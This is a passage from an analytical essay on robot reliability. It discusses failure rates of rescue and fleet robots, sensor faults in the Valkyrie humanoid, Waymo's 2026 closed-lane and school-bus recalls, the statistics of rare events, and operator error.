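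Radio links were another common weakness. Carlson and Murphy name limited wireless range and too little bandwidth for video among the main causes of failure. The Solem, the only wireless robot on the rubble pile, had the range problem. Its signal dropped in and out for a total of 1 minute 40 seconds. Seven minutes into the run, as the robot was on its way back, it lost the connection completely an estimated 30 to 40 feet from the entrance. The crew tried to drag it out by its safety rope, but the rope broke and they never recovered the robot. In the next phase, operators used steel cables.

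Despite all this, Murphy judged that the robots had performed well, mainly because rescue workers accepted them. They could go 5 to 20 meters into the rubble, while a camera on a pole reached about 2 meters. An unreliable robot can still be the best tool available, at least when a trained crew with spare parts is nearby.

### Why the studies disagree about causes

It would be convenient to know which part of a robot to improve first. The early studies give different answers:

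| Year | Evidence | MTBF | Main sources of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 13 robots over two years | 8 hours | Platform 42%, control system 29% |
| 2004 | 15 robots over three years | 24 hours | Control system 32%, then the mechanical platform |
| 2005 | Ten studies, 15 models | 6 to 20 hours | Effectors 50% in one study, control system 54% in another |

Part of the disagreement reflects real differences in how the robots fail. A duct-inspection robot in hot rubble and a military vehicle on a test range strain different parts, so we should expect them to break in different places. Differing definitions of the failure categories also contribute. A track that comes off could count as a platform failure in a scheme that has a category for the whole vehicle, and as an effector failure in one that divides the vehicle into subsystems.

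Chance probably accounts for some of the rest. If a study the size of PANTHER, with 35 failures, attributes half of them to one cause, the 95% range for the true share is about 34% to 66%, which is too wide to distinguish 42% from 54%.

The shares also don't show whether a part is getting better or worse. Between the 2003 and 2004 studies, the control system's share of failures rose from 29% to 32%. But the robots were failing a third as often, so control failures fell from roughly one every 28 hours to one every 75. The control system became the most common source of failures even as it grew more reliable, because other parts improved faster.

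Failures in later records also had a range of causes. Thierauf and Scheutz found that hardware was the most common cause of failure events in the dive reports of the deep-sea robot Sentry, as one might expect of a machine under great water pressure, but it did not cause the majority. Software, the environment and human error each caused a substantial share.

### Why failure rates add

Even a robot made of good parts can be unreliable if it needs all of them. Suppose each part has a constant failure rate, written λ, so that it survives for a time t with probability exp(−λt). If the parts fail independently and the robot stops when any of them fails, the robot's chance of survival is the product of the parts' chances:

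R(t) = exp(−λ₁t) × exp(−λ₂t) × … = exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)t)

When any part's failure stops the robot, the parts' failure rates add up, and the robot's mean time between failures (MTBF) is one divided by their sum. NASA's humanoid robot Valkyrie has 44 degrees of freedom, or separate joint movements. If the mechanism behind each one failed once in 1,000 hours on average, and any such failure ended the task, the joints alone would give the robot an MTBF of about 23 hours. It would get through an eight-hour day about 70% of the time, before counting failures in the computers, cameras, batteries and software.

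This also limits what an engineer can gain by fixing the part that fails most often. In the 2003 study, the platform caused 42% of failures, and the mean time between failures was 8 hours. Platforms that never failed would have raised that to only about 14 hours, because the other 58% of failures would have remained.

Designers can keep failure probabilities from adding up by including a spare, so that the robot stops only if both copies fail. If each of two sensors has a 5% chance of failing during a mission, the chance of losing both is 0.25%. As with retries, that figure assumes the failures are independent, but what makes one copy fail tends to make the other fail too. Heat that softens one track will also soften the other, and a backup copy of a program has the same bugs as the original.

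### How a sensor fault became a fall

Adding up failure rates treats each part as either working or broken. Many sensor faults are harder to handle because the sensor keeps reporting. Sentry's sensors sometimes flood and stop reporting, which software can detect. A sensor that returns plausible but wrong values gives no such sign, so the rest of the robot acts on those values.

The best-documented example comes from *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (Jorgensen, Lanighan and colleagues, 2019), which tested whether a humanoid robot could dispose of a bomb. The robot had to walk over stacked cinder blocks, squeeze between two barriers, open a car door, take out a bag and shut it inside a blast-proof vessel. An operator guided it from behind a curtain, without a direct view of the robot. Once the team could finish the course in under an hour, it recorded 33 timed runs, of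 which 14 failed. The robot fell in ten of the failed runs, and in the other four it stopped mid-step and could not continue.

Jorgensen and colleagues traced six of the ten falls to wrong readings from the force sensors in the soles of the feet. Temperature and the direction of the load could bias these sensors, which the controller used to decide whether a foot was on the ground.

The robot also estimated its position by adding up its steps, assuming that its standing foot did not slip. If it was wrong about which foot was on the ground, the estimate drifted, by up to about 10 centimeters on difficult terrain. Its map of safe footholds then no longer lined up with the actual blocks, so it could catch a toe on an edge or step where there was no safe surface.

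At each stage after the first, the software did more or less what its programmers intended, but with bad input. The design had no independent position check that could have corrected the drift, and the team was looking into adding one.

Jorgensen and colleagues also sort the falls by their immediate cause. Four involved a toe stubbed on a cinder block and two involved drift in the position estimate. These may well be the same six falls attributed to the sensors, but the paper does not match the two lists fall by fall. An analyst looking for the original defect would file them under hardware, while one looking at the last thing to go wrong would file them under navigation. Both would be right, which is another reason percentages from different studies don't agree.

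The other falls had more varied causes. In one, a very short time interval in a calculation produced a value that was not a number, which made the balance controller fail. In another, a foot lost its grip because dirt had built up on it. A third began when the robot bumped into the containment vessel and paused, and the operator canceled the walk. A bug then left the software with the wrong count of contact points with the ground, so its plan for balancing no longer matched the feet carrying the weight.

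Similar results tended to cluster across the series of runs. This makes sense if a fault persists until somebody finds it, whereas a constant failure rate would not produce such clusters. The team reports that it has since addressed the causes of these failures, so we cannot use the 33 runs to estimate how often the repaired robot would fall.

### What developers remember about bugs

Published reports of software faults are rarer than reports of broken tracks, partly because a programmer who fixes a crash the same afternoon has no reason to write it up. For *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems*, Wienke and Wrede (2017) therefore surveyed developers online in January 2015. They received 61 complete answers, 86% of them from university researchers.

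The developers rated hardware as the most frequent cause of failures. Ordinary logic errors ranked next, along with several problems that arise when people put a system together: wrong configuration settings, errors in coordinating the robot's next actions, faulty installation and broken communication between programs. The survey left the environment off its list of causes because a changed room is not a defect in the robot, but eight free-text answers mentioned it.

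The developers reported mean times between failures (MTBF) in two clusters, one of minutes to a few hours and the other of days to weeks. Wienke and Wrede suggest that some respondents may have had more mature systems or may have counted idle time despite the instructions, but the data don't show which explanation is correct.

The survey also collected 21 descriptions of typical bugs. Ten were basic programming errors, such as a program that reads memory not assigned to it and crashes, or one that keeps taking up memory without releasing it. The second kind, called a memory leak, does no visible harm until the memory runs out and the computer slows down or freezes. That may take far longer than a demonstration.

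Timing faults are harder to spot because each program seems to work by itself. One developer found that the planning system was using outdated information because the data did not arrive when something changed. The team discovered this only by comparing several log files side by side. In another system, noise in the data made the robot switch endlessly between two states.

Some bugs involve both hardware and software. One respondent described programs that hung because a loose wire, usually a USB cable, had disconnected a device they still had open. Either better error handling or a better plug would have prevented the freeze, so classifying the fault as hardware or software is rather arbitrary. Another developer had a robot whose software crashed immediately after starting. Two standard debugging tools found nothing because the team ran them on a desktop computer, where the error did not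 occur. Somebody eventually found the bug by accident.

Developers blamed hardware most often, yet the bugs they described were mostly in software. Wienke and Wrede point out that programmers notice a crash at once and may regard it as part of their normal work, so they don't remember it as a system failure. They also stress that the answers are opinions and memories, not measurements, and that they come from research systems. I think the survey is a good guide to the kinds of bugs that occur but a poor guide to their frequency.

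### A fleet of 96 robots

More recent robots send their logs to a central system, so researchers no longer need to rely on memory. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (October 2026) describes one working day in unusual detail. That day, 96 two-armed robots practiced packing phones into boxes. A learned policy running on remote servers controlled them, so each robot depended on a network connection as well as its own motors.

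Of the 30 fault incidents that day, 19 began with a computing or network fault, nine with a hardware fault in a chassis, joint, battery or sensor, and two with a robot that was not ready, for example because it was switched off. Computing and network faults affected 18 robots and lasted a median of 15 minutes. Hardware faults lasted a median of 8 minutes, but the longest lasted 72 minutes.

Some incidents had a common cause. Four neighboring robots stopped within two minutes of each other when a host computer ran out of memory, and they did not return that day. The paper groups incidents that began within two minutes of each other, which gives 19 separate fault events, or one every 22 minutes. Each robot had such an event only about once in 35 hours of operation, but failure rates add up across a fleet.

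The fleet's 660 robot-hours and 30 incidents give an MTBF of 22 hours per robot, close to the 24 hours that Carlson and colleagues reported in 2004. The comparison is loose because the new robots worked indoors at tables, and a dropped phone counted as a failed trial rather than a fault. Still, the interval between faults has not grown dramatically despite two decades of better components, perhaps because the robots now have many more parts and programs that can fail.

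Recovery had become faster. The fleet lost 8.3 robot-hours to faults, or about 17 minutes per incident. That was 1.3% of its operating time, while the older robots were out of service for nearly half of theirs. One robot lost the link to a motion sensor in its base at 11:24 and was working again at 11:37. Much of the difference between the fleets may come from the setting, because staff were on hand all day and the system could restart a failed program without stopping the other robots. A single day is also too short to show much wear.

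Although the robots were the same model, the number of episodes each completed ranged from 45 to 222, and their median episode length ranged from 0.6 to 4.2 minutes. A high count is not necessarily a good sign, because trials that fail early end sooner. The nine hardware faults occurred on six of the 96 robots, whereas we would expect nine random faults to affect eight or nine robots. The sample is small, but this suggests that a few robots had recurring defects.

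### Humanoids on the factory floor

Wear takes months to appear, so the more relevant evidence comes from robots that have worked regular shifts, and there is little of it for humanoids. Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), a Russian summary of an article in The Economist, lists unreliable mechanisms, limited durability and high cost as the reasons humanoids cannot yet replace workers on a large scale. The summary reports a general judgment second-hand, and manufacturers hold most of the failure counts that would support it.

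Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes an 11-month deployment at a car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the company's second-generation humanoid robot placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for welding. The robot worked ten-hour shifts Monday to Friday, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

Hardware failed most often in the forearm, which had to fit three directions of wrist movement into a tight space and was hard to keep cool as a result. A small circuit board in the forearm passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors, through cables that moved with the arm. In the next model, Figure removed both the board and the moving cables and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer, which left fewer parts that could fail. The redesign is also fairly credible evidence that these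 parts contributed to the failures, because a company has little reason to redesign a part that works or to report a weakness its product doesn't have.

The account gives much less detail about how often the robot failed. Figure mentions "minimal hardware failures" without giving a number. It had set targets of more than 99% correct placement and no human interventions in a shift, but Assembly Magazine noted that the company did not share data on how well the robots met them.

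The second target, that 95% of ten-hour shifts pass without any failure, would require a mean time between failures (MTBF) of about 195 hours. At that rate, the robot could fail about six times in 1,250 hours, counting every jammed gripper or software crash that made somebody pause or reset it.

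## Perception errors and rare situations

A robot with sound motors and bug-free software can still fail because it misjudges what is in front of it. Failure reports often group three different problems under "perception". In a missed detection, the sensors do not register an object, perhaps because something blocks the view. In a wrong label, the system registers the object but takes it for something else. In an interpretation failure, the system identifies the object correctly but does not work out how to respond to it. For example, a car might recognize a police officer with a raised hand but drive on.

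A second camera angle can fix a missed detection, and more training images can fix a wrong label. Neither helps much with an interpretation failure, because the system has already detected and labeled the objects correctly.

### A harvesting robot among the leaves

Farm robots have a lot of trouble with the first two problems. *A Sweet Pepper Harvesting Robot for Protected Cropping Environments* (Lehnert, Sa and colleagues, 2018) describes Harvey, a robot that picks sweet peppers grown under cover. Harvey uses a camera to find a pepper and estimate its position and orientation. A suction cup then grips the fruit, and an oscillating blade cuts the peduncle, the short stalk that joins the pepper to the plant.

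In a field trial, the pepper-harvesting robot Harvey harvested 76.5% of the peppers it attempted, compared with 58% for the previous version. Both figures come from what Lehnert and colleagues call a modified scenario. Results from an earlier pepper-picking robot suggest how much such modifications can matter. That robot harvested 6% of peppers in an unmodified crop and 33% after its developers removed the leaves that hid the fruit and thinned the clusters.

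Missed detections probably explain much of that difference, because leaves hide peppers from the camera. But removing leaves also gives the arm more room to move, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better visibility. Even in the simplified crop, the robot failed in two of every three attempts.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem with the peduncle, which is green and surrounded by green stems and leaves. Lehnert and colleagues measured how well Harvey marks the peduncle in an image with the F₁ score, which penalizes missed and wrongly marked parts equally:

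F₁ = 2h / (2h + m + w)

Here h is the amount of peduncle the system marks correctly, m is the amount it misses, and w is the amount of leaf, stem or fruit it marks by mistake. A new neural network, combined with a filter that uses depth data, raised the score from 0.302 to 0.564. If m and w were equal, the higher score would mean the system found 56% of the peduncle and that 44% of what it marked was something else. Harvey could still pick three peppers in four because it needs only one good place to cut.

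A perception error may also look like another kind of failure. A suction cup holds only if it seals completely, so a robot that misjudges which way a pepper faces may lose its grip, and the log will probably record a failed grasp. Many harvesting robots also plan the whole movement from a single look, so if the arm pushes the plant aside, the pepper is no longer where the robot saw it.

Lehnert and colleagues expect that active vision, in which the robot moves its camera to see around obstacles, would help it find peppers and peduncles in dense foliage. They also cite a 2014 review of 50 harvesting projects, which found that performance had not improved substantially in 30 years despite better sensors and computers. Harvey's improvement came mainly from a neural network that did not exist when the review appeared, so the review may be too pessimistic a guide to later progress.

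### Seeing the hazard and doing the wrong thing

The best-documented interpretation failures involve driverless taxis, or robotaxis. Much of the evidence comes from recall filings that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has sent to NHTSA. Since Waymo owns the cars, a recall usually means a software update.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a Waymo car on a faster road could slow down but fail to stop for a flooded lane it might not be able to cross, even after its sensors had detected the water and its software had labeled it a possible hazard.

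School buses led to a similar recall. US drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would sometimes set off again before the lights went out. The cars had evidently recognized the bus, since they stopped for it. The filing also mentions features that keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, which suggests that a rule to clear the way may have conflicted with the rule to stay stopped.

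### Waymo's closed lanes

The longest series of these failures involves freeway construction. Waymo began offering freeway rides around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past a ramp-closure sign into a planned work zone in Phoenix, and on April 19 its cars did the same thing five more times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help its cars better identify closures.

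On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons, joined by "and/or": the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or it did not recognize the work zone. The first would be an interpretation failure, and the second would be a missed detection or a wrong label. The "and/or" leaves it unclear how often each occurred. A passenger in one of the cars told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, which would fit software having trouble weighing competing hazards, though a passenger can only guess at the cause.

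News reports such as ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) put the total at "at least 13" entries, six in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. The total may be higher, because Waymo wrote in its filing that it considered "these and other events." Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on June 8 to recall all 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway trips. The filing NHTSA received on June 17 described the fix as still to come. According to the July 2 update, Waymo began installing new software on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25 and had updated every car by June 29. The new software was better at recognizing work zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a work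 zone.

Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the fall. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the November recall filing lists eight closed-lane events between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated its software so that its cars would encounter closed lanes less often. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that three more cars entered a coned-off section on November 9.

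The recall filing puts an entry after the update, which would mean that the update failed within days. But *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Long Beach Post, 2026) reports that, according to the California DMV, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5, before the update. These may be two separate incidents, or one of the dates may be wrong. If the only three-car entry took place on November 5, it doesn't count against the update.

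On November 6, another Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were carrying out a traffic break on Interstate 280, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way. In a traffic break, patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all lanes to keep traffic behind them, usually to clear the road ahead for workers. Hogan, who explains the practice in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, had never heard of it before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the first time, assuming that an officer swerving with lights on did not want to be passed. The Waymo car presumably detected the patrol cars, since it steered around them, but it did not treat them as a signal to stay back.

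The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on November 11. According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the agency cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering work zones despite earlier corrective actions. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has fixed the problem. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets, but its cars kept running on ordinary streets.

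On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars, apparently its entire driverless fleet. One recall, involving closed lanes, still had no permanent fix at the end of the month, so the interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Waymo says none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury.

The other recall concerned police officers and other emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo completed the fix for this recall on November 6, before filing it. The incident combined two of the problems. The car lost sight of the officer, which is a missed detection, and it also failed to apply something a human driver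 would know, that an order to wait still applies when a truck passes in front of the person who gave it.

### How the crash record can be good anyway

In September 2026, two months before these recalls, Waymo published a comparison with human drivers. Over 271 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). The reduction was 82% overall and even larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists.

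If 841 is 82% of the expected number, Waymo's method predicted about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers, and Waymo's cars had about 185. That is roughly 3.8 per million miles for the human benchmark and 0.7 for Waymo.

The first of those numbers is a count, but the second is an estimate of what would have happened if people had driven the same miles, and the comparison depends heavily on that estimate. Kalra and Paddock's national figure for 2013 was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or about 0.8 per million. Against that figure, Waymo would hardly look better than average. Waymo has good reasons to use a higher benchmark, because city streets have more crashes per mile than the national mix of roads, and because people don't report every injury to the police. But a reader who wants to verify the 82% needs to check those adjustments first, since Koopman's warning about flattering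 baselines applies to them.

An outside study points in the same direction. IIHS examined about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes, so chance alone could shift it by about a quarter in either direction, which is much less than the difference between the two rates.

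Hughes (2026) criticizes the IIHS result in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objecting that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. IIHS had to discard most of the records before making the comparison, and each exclusion was a judgment. The advantage may also vary by city. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Still, two analyses with different methods both found a large reduction, and only a very large error in the human benchmark would turn it into an increase.

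A good crash record is compatible with the recalls because the cars caused no injuries when entering closed lanes, so those incidents add nothing to a count of injury crashes. The 82% figure is the same whether a car drives at speed past a road crew without hitting anyone or takes the correct exit.

An overall average can also hide a weakness in rare situations. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 95 in ordinary traffic and five in unusual situations such as road closures. Over the same distance, a driverless fleet has 90% fewer crashes in ordinary traffic but twice as many in unusual situations. Its total is 9.5 plus 10, or about 80% fewer than the human drivers, even though it is twice as dangerous to people working in closed lanes. These numbers are invented, but they show that an 82% overall reduction can't establish whether Waymo's cars are safer than human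 drivers around road works. Nobody has shown that they are worse. Human drivers certainly enter closed lanes too, and we would need to know how often to make the comparison.

Freeway driving is also fairly new for Waymo, so its cars presumably drove most of the 271 million miles on ordinary streets. Those miles are weak evidence about how the cars handle a closed freeway lane.

### The arithmetic of rare events

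The expected number of times that a system will meet a situation is the rate at which the situation occurs multiplied by the exposure:

expected encounters = r × m

Here r is the number of encounters per mile and m is the number of miles. If encounters are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−r × m). For a situation that a car meets once in ten million miles on average, the results are as follows:

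| Miles driven | Expected encounters | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (a small pilot) | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1.3 million (Google's autonomous total when Kalra and Paddock wrote) | 0.13 | 12% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 271 million (Waymo's driverless total) | 27 | nearly 100% |

The team running a small pilot will almost certainly never see a situation that occurs about once every 10 million miles. A fleet of 4,488 of the same cars, each driving 150 miles a day on the same roads, would meet it about every 15 days, simply because the fleet drives more miles.

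The closed-lane recall allows a rough check with real numbers. The fleet of 4,488 cars had 11 recorded events from October 1 to November 9, or one every three or four days. That is about one event per 16,000 days of operation, or 45 years for a single car. The true interval is shorter for a car that regularly uses freeways, since many of the cars rarely or never did. Even if it were ten times shorter, a team testing 20 such cars would wait an average of nearly three months to see the problem once.

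The failure rate is the encounter rate multiplied by the probability that the system handles the situation badly, and a pilot provides little information about that probability either. If a test car meets two closed lanes and handles both correctly, the zero-failure bound is so loose that the car could still get most closures wrong.

The formula's assumption of independence also makes fleets look safer than they are. Dozens of cars running the same software can encounter a single overnight closure within hours. One human driver's confusion in a work zone does little to predict whether the next driver will be confused, but the seven Waymo cars that entered coned-off lanes on one day were probably repeating one mistake. Rare failures may therefore go unseen for months and then occur in a batch.

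### What test drivers wrote down

Before driverless cars carried passengers, the main public record of their mistakes came from the disengagement reports that companies testing in California had to file each year. Google's first report covers about 424,000 miles up to November 2015 and lists 341 disengagements, or one every 1,244 miles. In 272 of them the car's systems detected a failure, and in the other 69 the test driver took over for safety. Google replayed those 69 in simulation and found that the car would have hit something in 13.

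Google assigned each disengagement a cause. The most common was a "perception discrepancy" (119 cases), followed by software discrepancies (80), unwanted maneuvers (55) and hardware discrepancies (39). Less common causes were reckless behavior by other road users (23), weather (13), wrong predictions of what others would do (8), construction zones (3) and emergency vehicles (1).

These categories do not match the three perception problems very well. A perception discrepancy could be a missed detection or a wrong label, and an interpretation failure would probably appear as an unwanted maneuver. Construction zones and emergency vehicles, the last two entries, together made up about 1% of the list, but a decade later they were the subject of fleet-wide recalls. An engineer setting priorities from the 2015 list would reasonably have started with other categories.

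The reports could not support ranking companies by miles per disengagement, although journalists often did so. Each company decided how to describe the causes of its disengagements and how readily its test drivers should take over, so a cautious company could appear to have worse software. Routes mattered at least as much. A team that sought out crowded downtown streets to find problems would report more disengagements per mile than a team that practiced in quiet suburbs, even if the downtown team had better software. Companies could also do their hardest testing in another state, where California's rules did not apply.

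Comparing a company's reports over time avoids some of these difficulties, provided that its routes and instructions stayed the same. They rarely did, because companies usually send their cars to harder places as the cars improve.

### Why fixing known cases need not fix the class

Companies learn about rare situations mostly by meeting them, and then they fix how the car handles them. How well this works depends on how many kinds of rare situation there are. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, and a car meets each one once every ten million miles on average. It will then meet one of the 1,000 about every 10,000 miles. After ten million miles, engineers will have seen about 632 of the kinds at least once. Even if they fix all 632 perfectly, the car will still meet one of the remaining 368 about every 27,000 miles. Another ten million miles of driving and fixing would lengthen that interval to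 about 74,000 miles.

The failure rate keeps falling, but ten million miles of perfect repairs cut it by a factor of less than three. Progress is slower with real long tails, because some kinds of failure are far rarer than others. The common ones get fixed first, and each remaining one takes longer to find.

A company can use its own log to estimate the chance that the next situation its robots encounter will be of a kind not seen before. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If a log contains 1,000 odd events and 368 of them are one of a kind, the chance that the next odd event will be of a new kind is about 37%.

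All this assumes that engineers can tell which situations are of the same kind, which is the harder part. To a human driver, a ramp-closure sign in Phoenix and a line of cones near San Francisco both mean that the road is closed. Waymo introduced measures against the Phoenix failures in the spring, but its cars failed at a different arrangement of signs and cones in May. The June software covered both arrangements, yet the cars still had trouble with closed lanes in October. Each fix probably covered the arrangements engineers were working with and some similar ones, but not the general idea of a closed road.

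Fixing one error can also cause another. Waymo attributed the May entries partly to software that gave too much weight to other freeway hazards, and the remedy gave more weight to work zones. If that weight were too high, a car might brake hard for a few stray cones on an open freeway, which is also dangerous. The right balance depends on the scene, so engineers can't solve the problem by raising one setting.

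The school-bus recall followed the same course as the closed-lane case. Waymo reported in December 2025 that every affected car had the updated software. In November 2026, after many more incidents in which Waymo cars passed stopped buses, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the violations took place after the update, according to Claims Journal. The fix was therefore incomplete, but it may still have helped. We can't tell whether the cars became less likely to pass a stopped bus without knowing how many they met before and after the update.

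The same record also allows a more hopeful view. Hogan expects Waymo to solve the social side of driving case by case, as people do when they learn, but a fleet can learn a fix all at once. In June, Waymo updated all 3,871 cars within two weeks, while every new human driver has to learn about traffic breaks separately. If a company finds and fixes problems faster than it expands into new places, its cars will get safer even though the list of rare situations never ends. In returning to freeways in June, however, Waymo put its cars back among closures before anyone could know how much of that class of situations the new software covered.

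## Errors by operators, users and bystanders

Operators, users and bystanders can each cause a robot failure or prevent one. Murphy, in *Humans and Robots in Off-Normal Applications and Emergencies* (2019), attributes more than half of the failures in disaster deployments to human error. Thierauf and Scheutz, however, found that hardware caused more failures than people did on the deep-sea robot Sentry. The settings differ, and so does the meaning of "human error", which can cover anything from pressing the wrong button to a bad design.

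### Slips, mistakes and social errors

An operator who intends the right action but carries it out wrongly makes a slip, while one who intends the wrong action makes a mistake. In August 2006, a pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada tried to retract the landing gear of a Predator drone, pressed the wrong switch and shut off the engine. The crash caused more than $1.4 million in damage to the aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*. The pilot's error was a slip, but it would have been a mistake if the pilot had shut off the engine believing it should be off.

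Carlson classified 44 representative failures from 13 studies of rescue and military robots and found that slips were more common than mistakes among the human failures. The sample is small and selected, so it is a weak guide to how common slips are in general. If the finding holds, it affects the remedy, because better instructions can correct a mistake, but someone who makes a slip already knows the instructions. For slips, a design change such as moving two switches apart would probably help more.

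Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, divide robot failures into technical failures, which come from hardware or software, and interaction failures, which come from the robot's interactions with its surroundings, other machines and people. The human causes they list include lapses of memory or attention, such as forgetting to turn a robot off, and deliberate violations, such as steering it into a wall.

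Honig and Oron-Gilad classify both human errors and social norm violations as interaction failures. A robot violates a social norm when it breaks a rule of ordinary behavior, such as by looking away from a person while talking to them. A robot can therefore fail even when all its components work. They also count behavior that the designers intended but that people perceive as wrong. They rate each failure separately for its effect on the robot's functioning and on people's willingness to accept the robot afterwards. For example, a delivery robot that cut through a funeral procession might still arrive on time but lose the acceptance of people on that street.

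### How a person notices a failure and responds

Honig and Oron-Gilad's model, adapted from research on how people process warnings, describes what has to happen before an untrained person can fix a robot's failure. The robot has to show a symptom or send a warning. The person has to notice it, pay attention long enough to understand it, and fit it with what they already believe about the robot. They then need a reason to act, an idea of what to do and the ability to do it. A problem at any stage can block the later ones.

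Some robot vacuum cleaners, for example, show an amber light when they can't start cleaning. An owner in the next room won't see it. An owner who does see it may think the battery is charging, and one who reads it correctly may still not know which part of the robot to clean. A sound would reach the owner in the next room, but a simple tone can't explain the cause. A phone app can, but the user has to look away from the robot to read it, which could be dangerous if the robot is still moving.

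Honig and Oron-Gilad found 52 studies of how people deal with robot failures. Almost all looked at technical failures, a few looked at social norm violations, and none focused on human errors. The literature therefore offered no way to recover from a user's error comparable to the "undo" command in ordinary software. Only one study examined failures outdoors, and none focused on people over 75, although older people are likely users of home robots.

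Most of the failures were staged. In about half of the experiments a hidden person controlled the robot, and in the other half the researchers programmed it to go wrong. Participants usually had little at stake, so they may have been more patient with a faulty robot than someone who needs it to bring medicine would be. Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* that robots still often fail to detect the errors people make.

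### Search missions with and without an operator

In a field experiment reported in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) measured how much trained operators add to a robot team's performance. They analyzed 16 search missions modeled on the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which robots look for objects underground. Four were earlier runs in caves, where operators steered the robots directly for less than nine minutes in four hours. Because the robots seemed to need so little help, the researchers designed the other 12 missions as a controlled comparison.

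Two expert operators, each with about 100 runs of experience, took part in tests at a site in Brisbane. In each half-hour mission, three or four tracked and legged robots searched for 16 objects, such as helmets, ropes and a mannequin. Each operator first ran a mission with full control, then watched the robots search the same course alone. Even in the autonomous missions, the operator confirmed the robots' detections, and safety observers carrying emergency stops followed the robots.

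With an operator in control, the teams found 90 of 96 objects. Robinson and colleagues report 81 for the autonomous missions, but their mission-by-mission results add up to 79. The higher figure apparently includes two objects that the operator confirmed after time ran out.

| Course and operator | Objects found with operator control | Objects found by robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, operator 1 | 15 | 15 |
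| Course 1, operator 2 | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, operator 1 | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, operator 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, operator 2 | 16 | 16 |

Most of the difference comes from one pair of missions on course 2, where an added obstacle left only a narrow gap. In the autonomous mission, a robot got through the gap but then did not continue, because the software had generated no further task for it there. The operator thought a short push past the obstacle or a couple of waypoints would have been enough. Without that pair, the totals are 76 and 72 out of 80. Operators therefore helped a lot in one mission and little in most others, so the average improvement of about 10% is not typical.

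There were too few risky events to show whether operators made the missions safer. When the robots searched alone, one got caught on equipment, one fell, and one pulled temporary fencing into its tracks. When operators could step in, one robot fell into a ditch, and a safety observer stopped another on a steep ramp before it could fall. Robinson and colleagues calculate a 34% lower rate with operators, but that compares three events with two, which is as evenly as five events can split.

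The interviews are more informative about which failures an operator might have prevented. One operator watched a legged robot walk into a grassy area during an autonomous mission and would have moved it away, which might have prevented its fall. But the interviews also describe an earlier cave run in which operators lost confidence in the robots, took over and rolled them, damaging the hardware. After watching the autonomous missions, the operators expected to intervene less.

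Stress also affected operators' judgment. One operator felt a greater urge to intervene and attributed it partly to a bad mood after trouble with the robots. Another mentioned "panic" as a reason for taking the controls. Teams also reported operator errors at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, where the robots' tasks were timed.

Murphy explains such errors as a mismatch between the demands of the work and the operator's capacity to meet them. An unfamiliar sensor, a poor display or a new teammate raises the demands, while lost sleep and worry reduce the capacity. During the 2018 eruption of Kilauea in Hawaii, a drone team worked for more than 24 hours across May 17 and 18. On May 17, a drone hovered instead of climbing to take its pictures because nobody had reset an altitude limit from an earlier flight. Murphy plausibly attributes this lapse to fatigue, although rested pilots also forget to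 change settings.

### Users who expect too much

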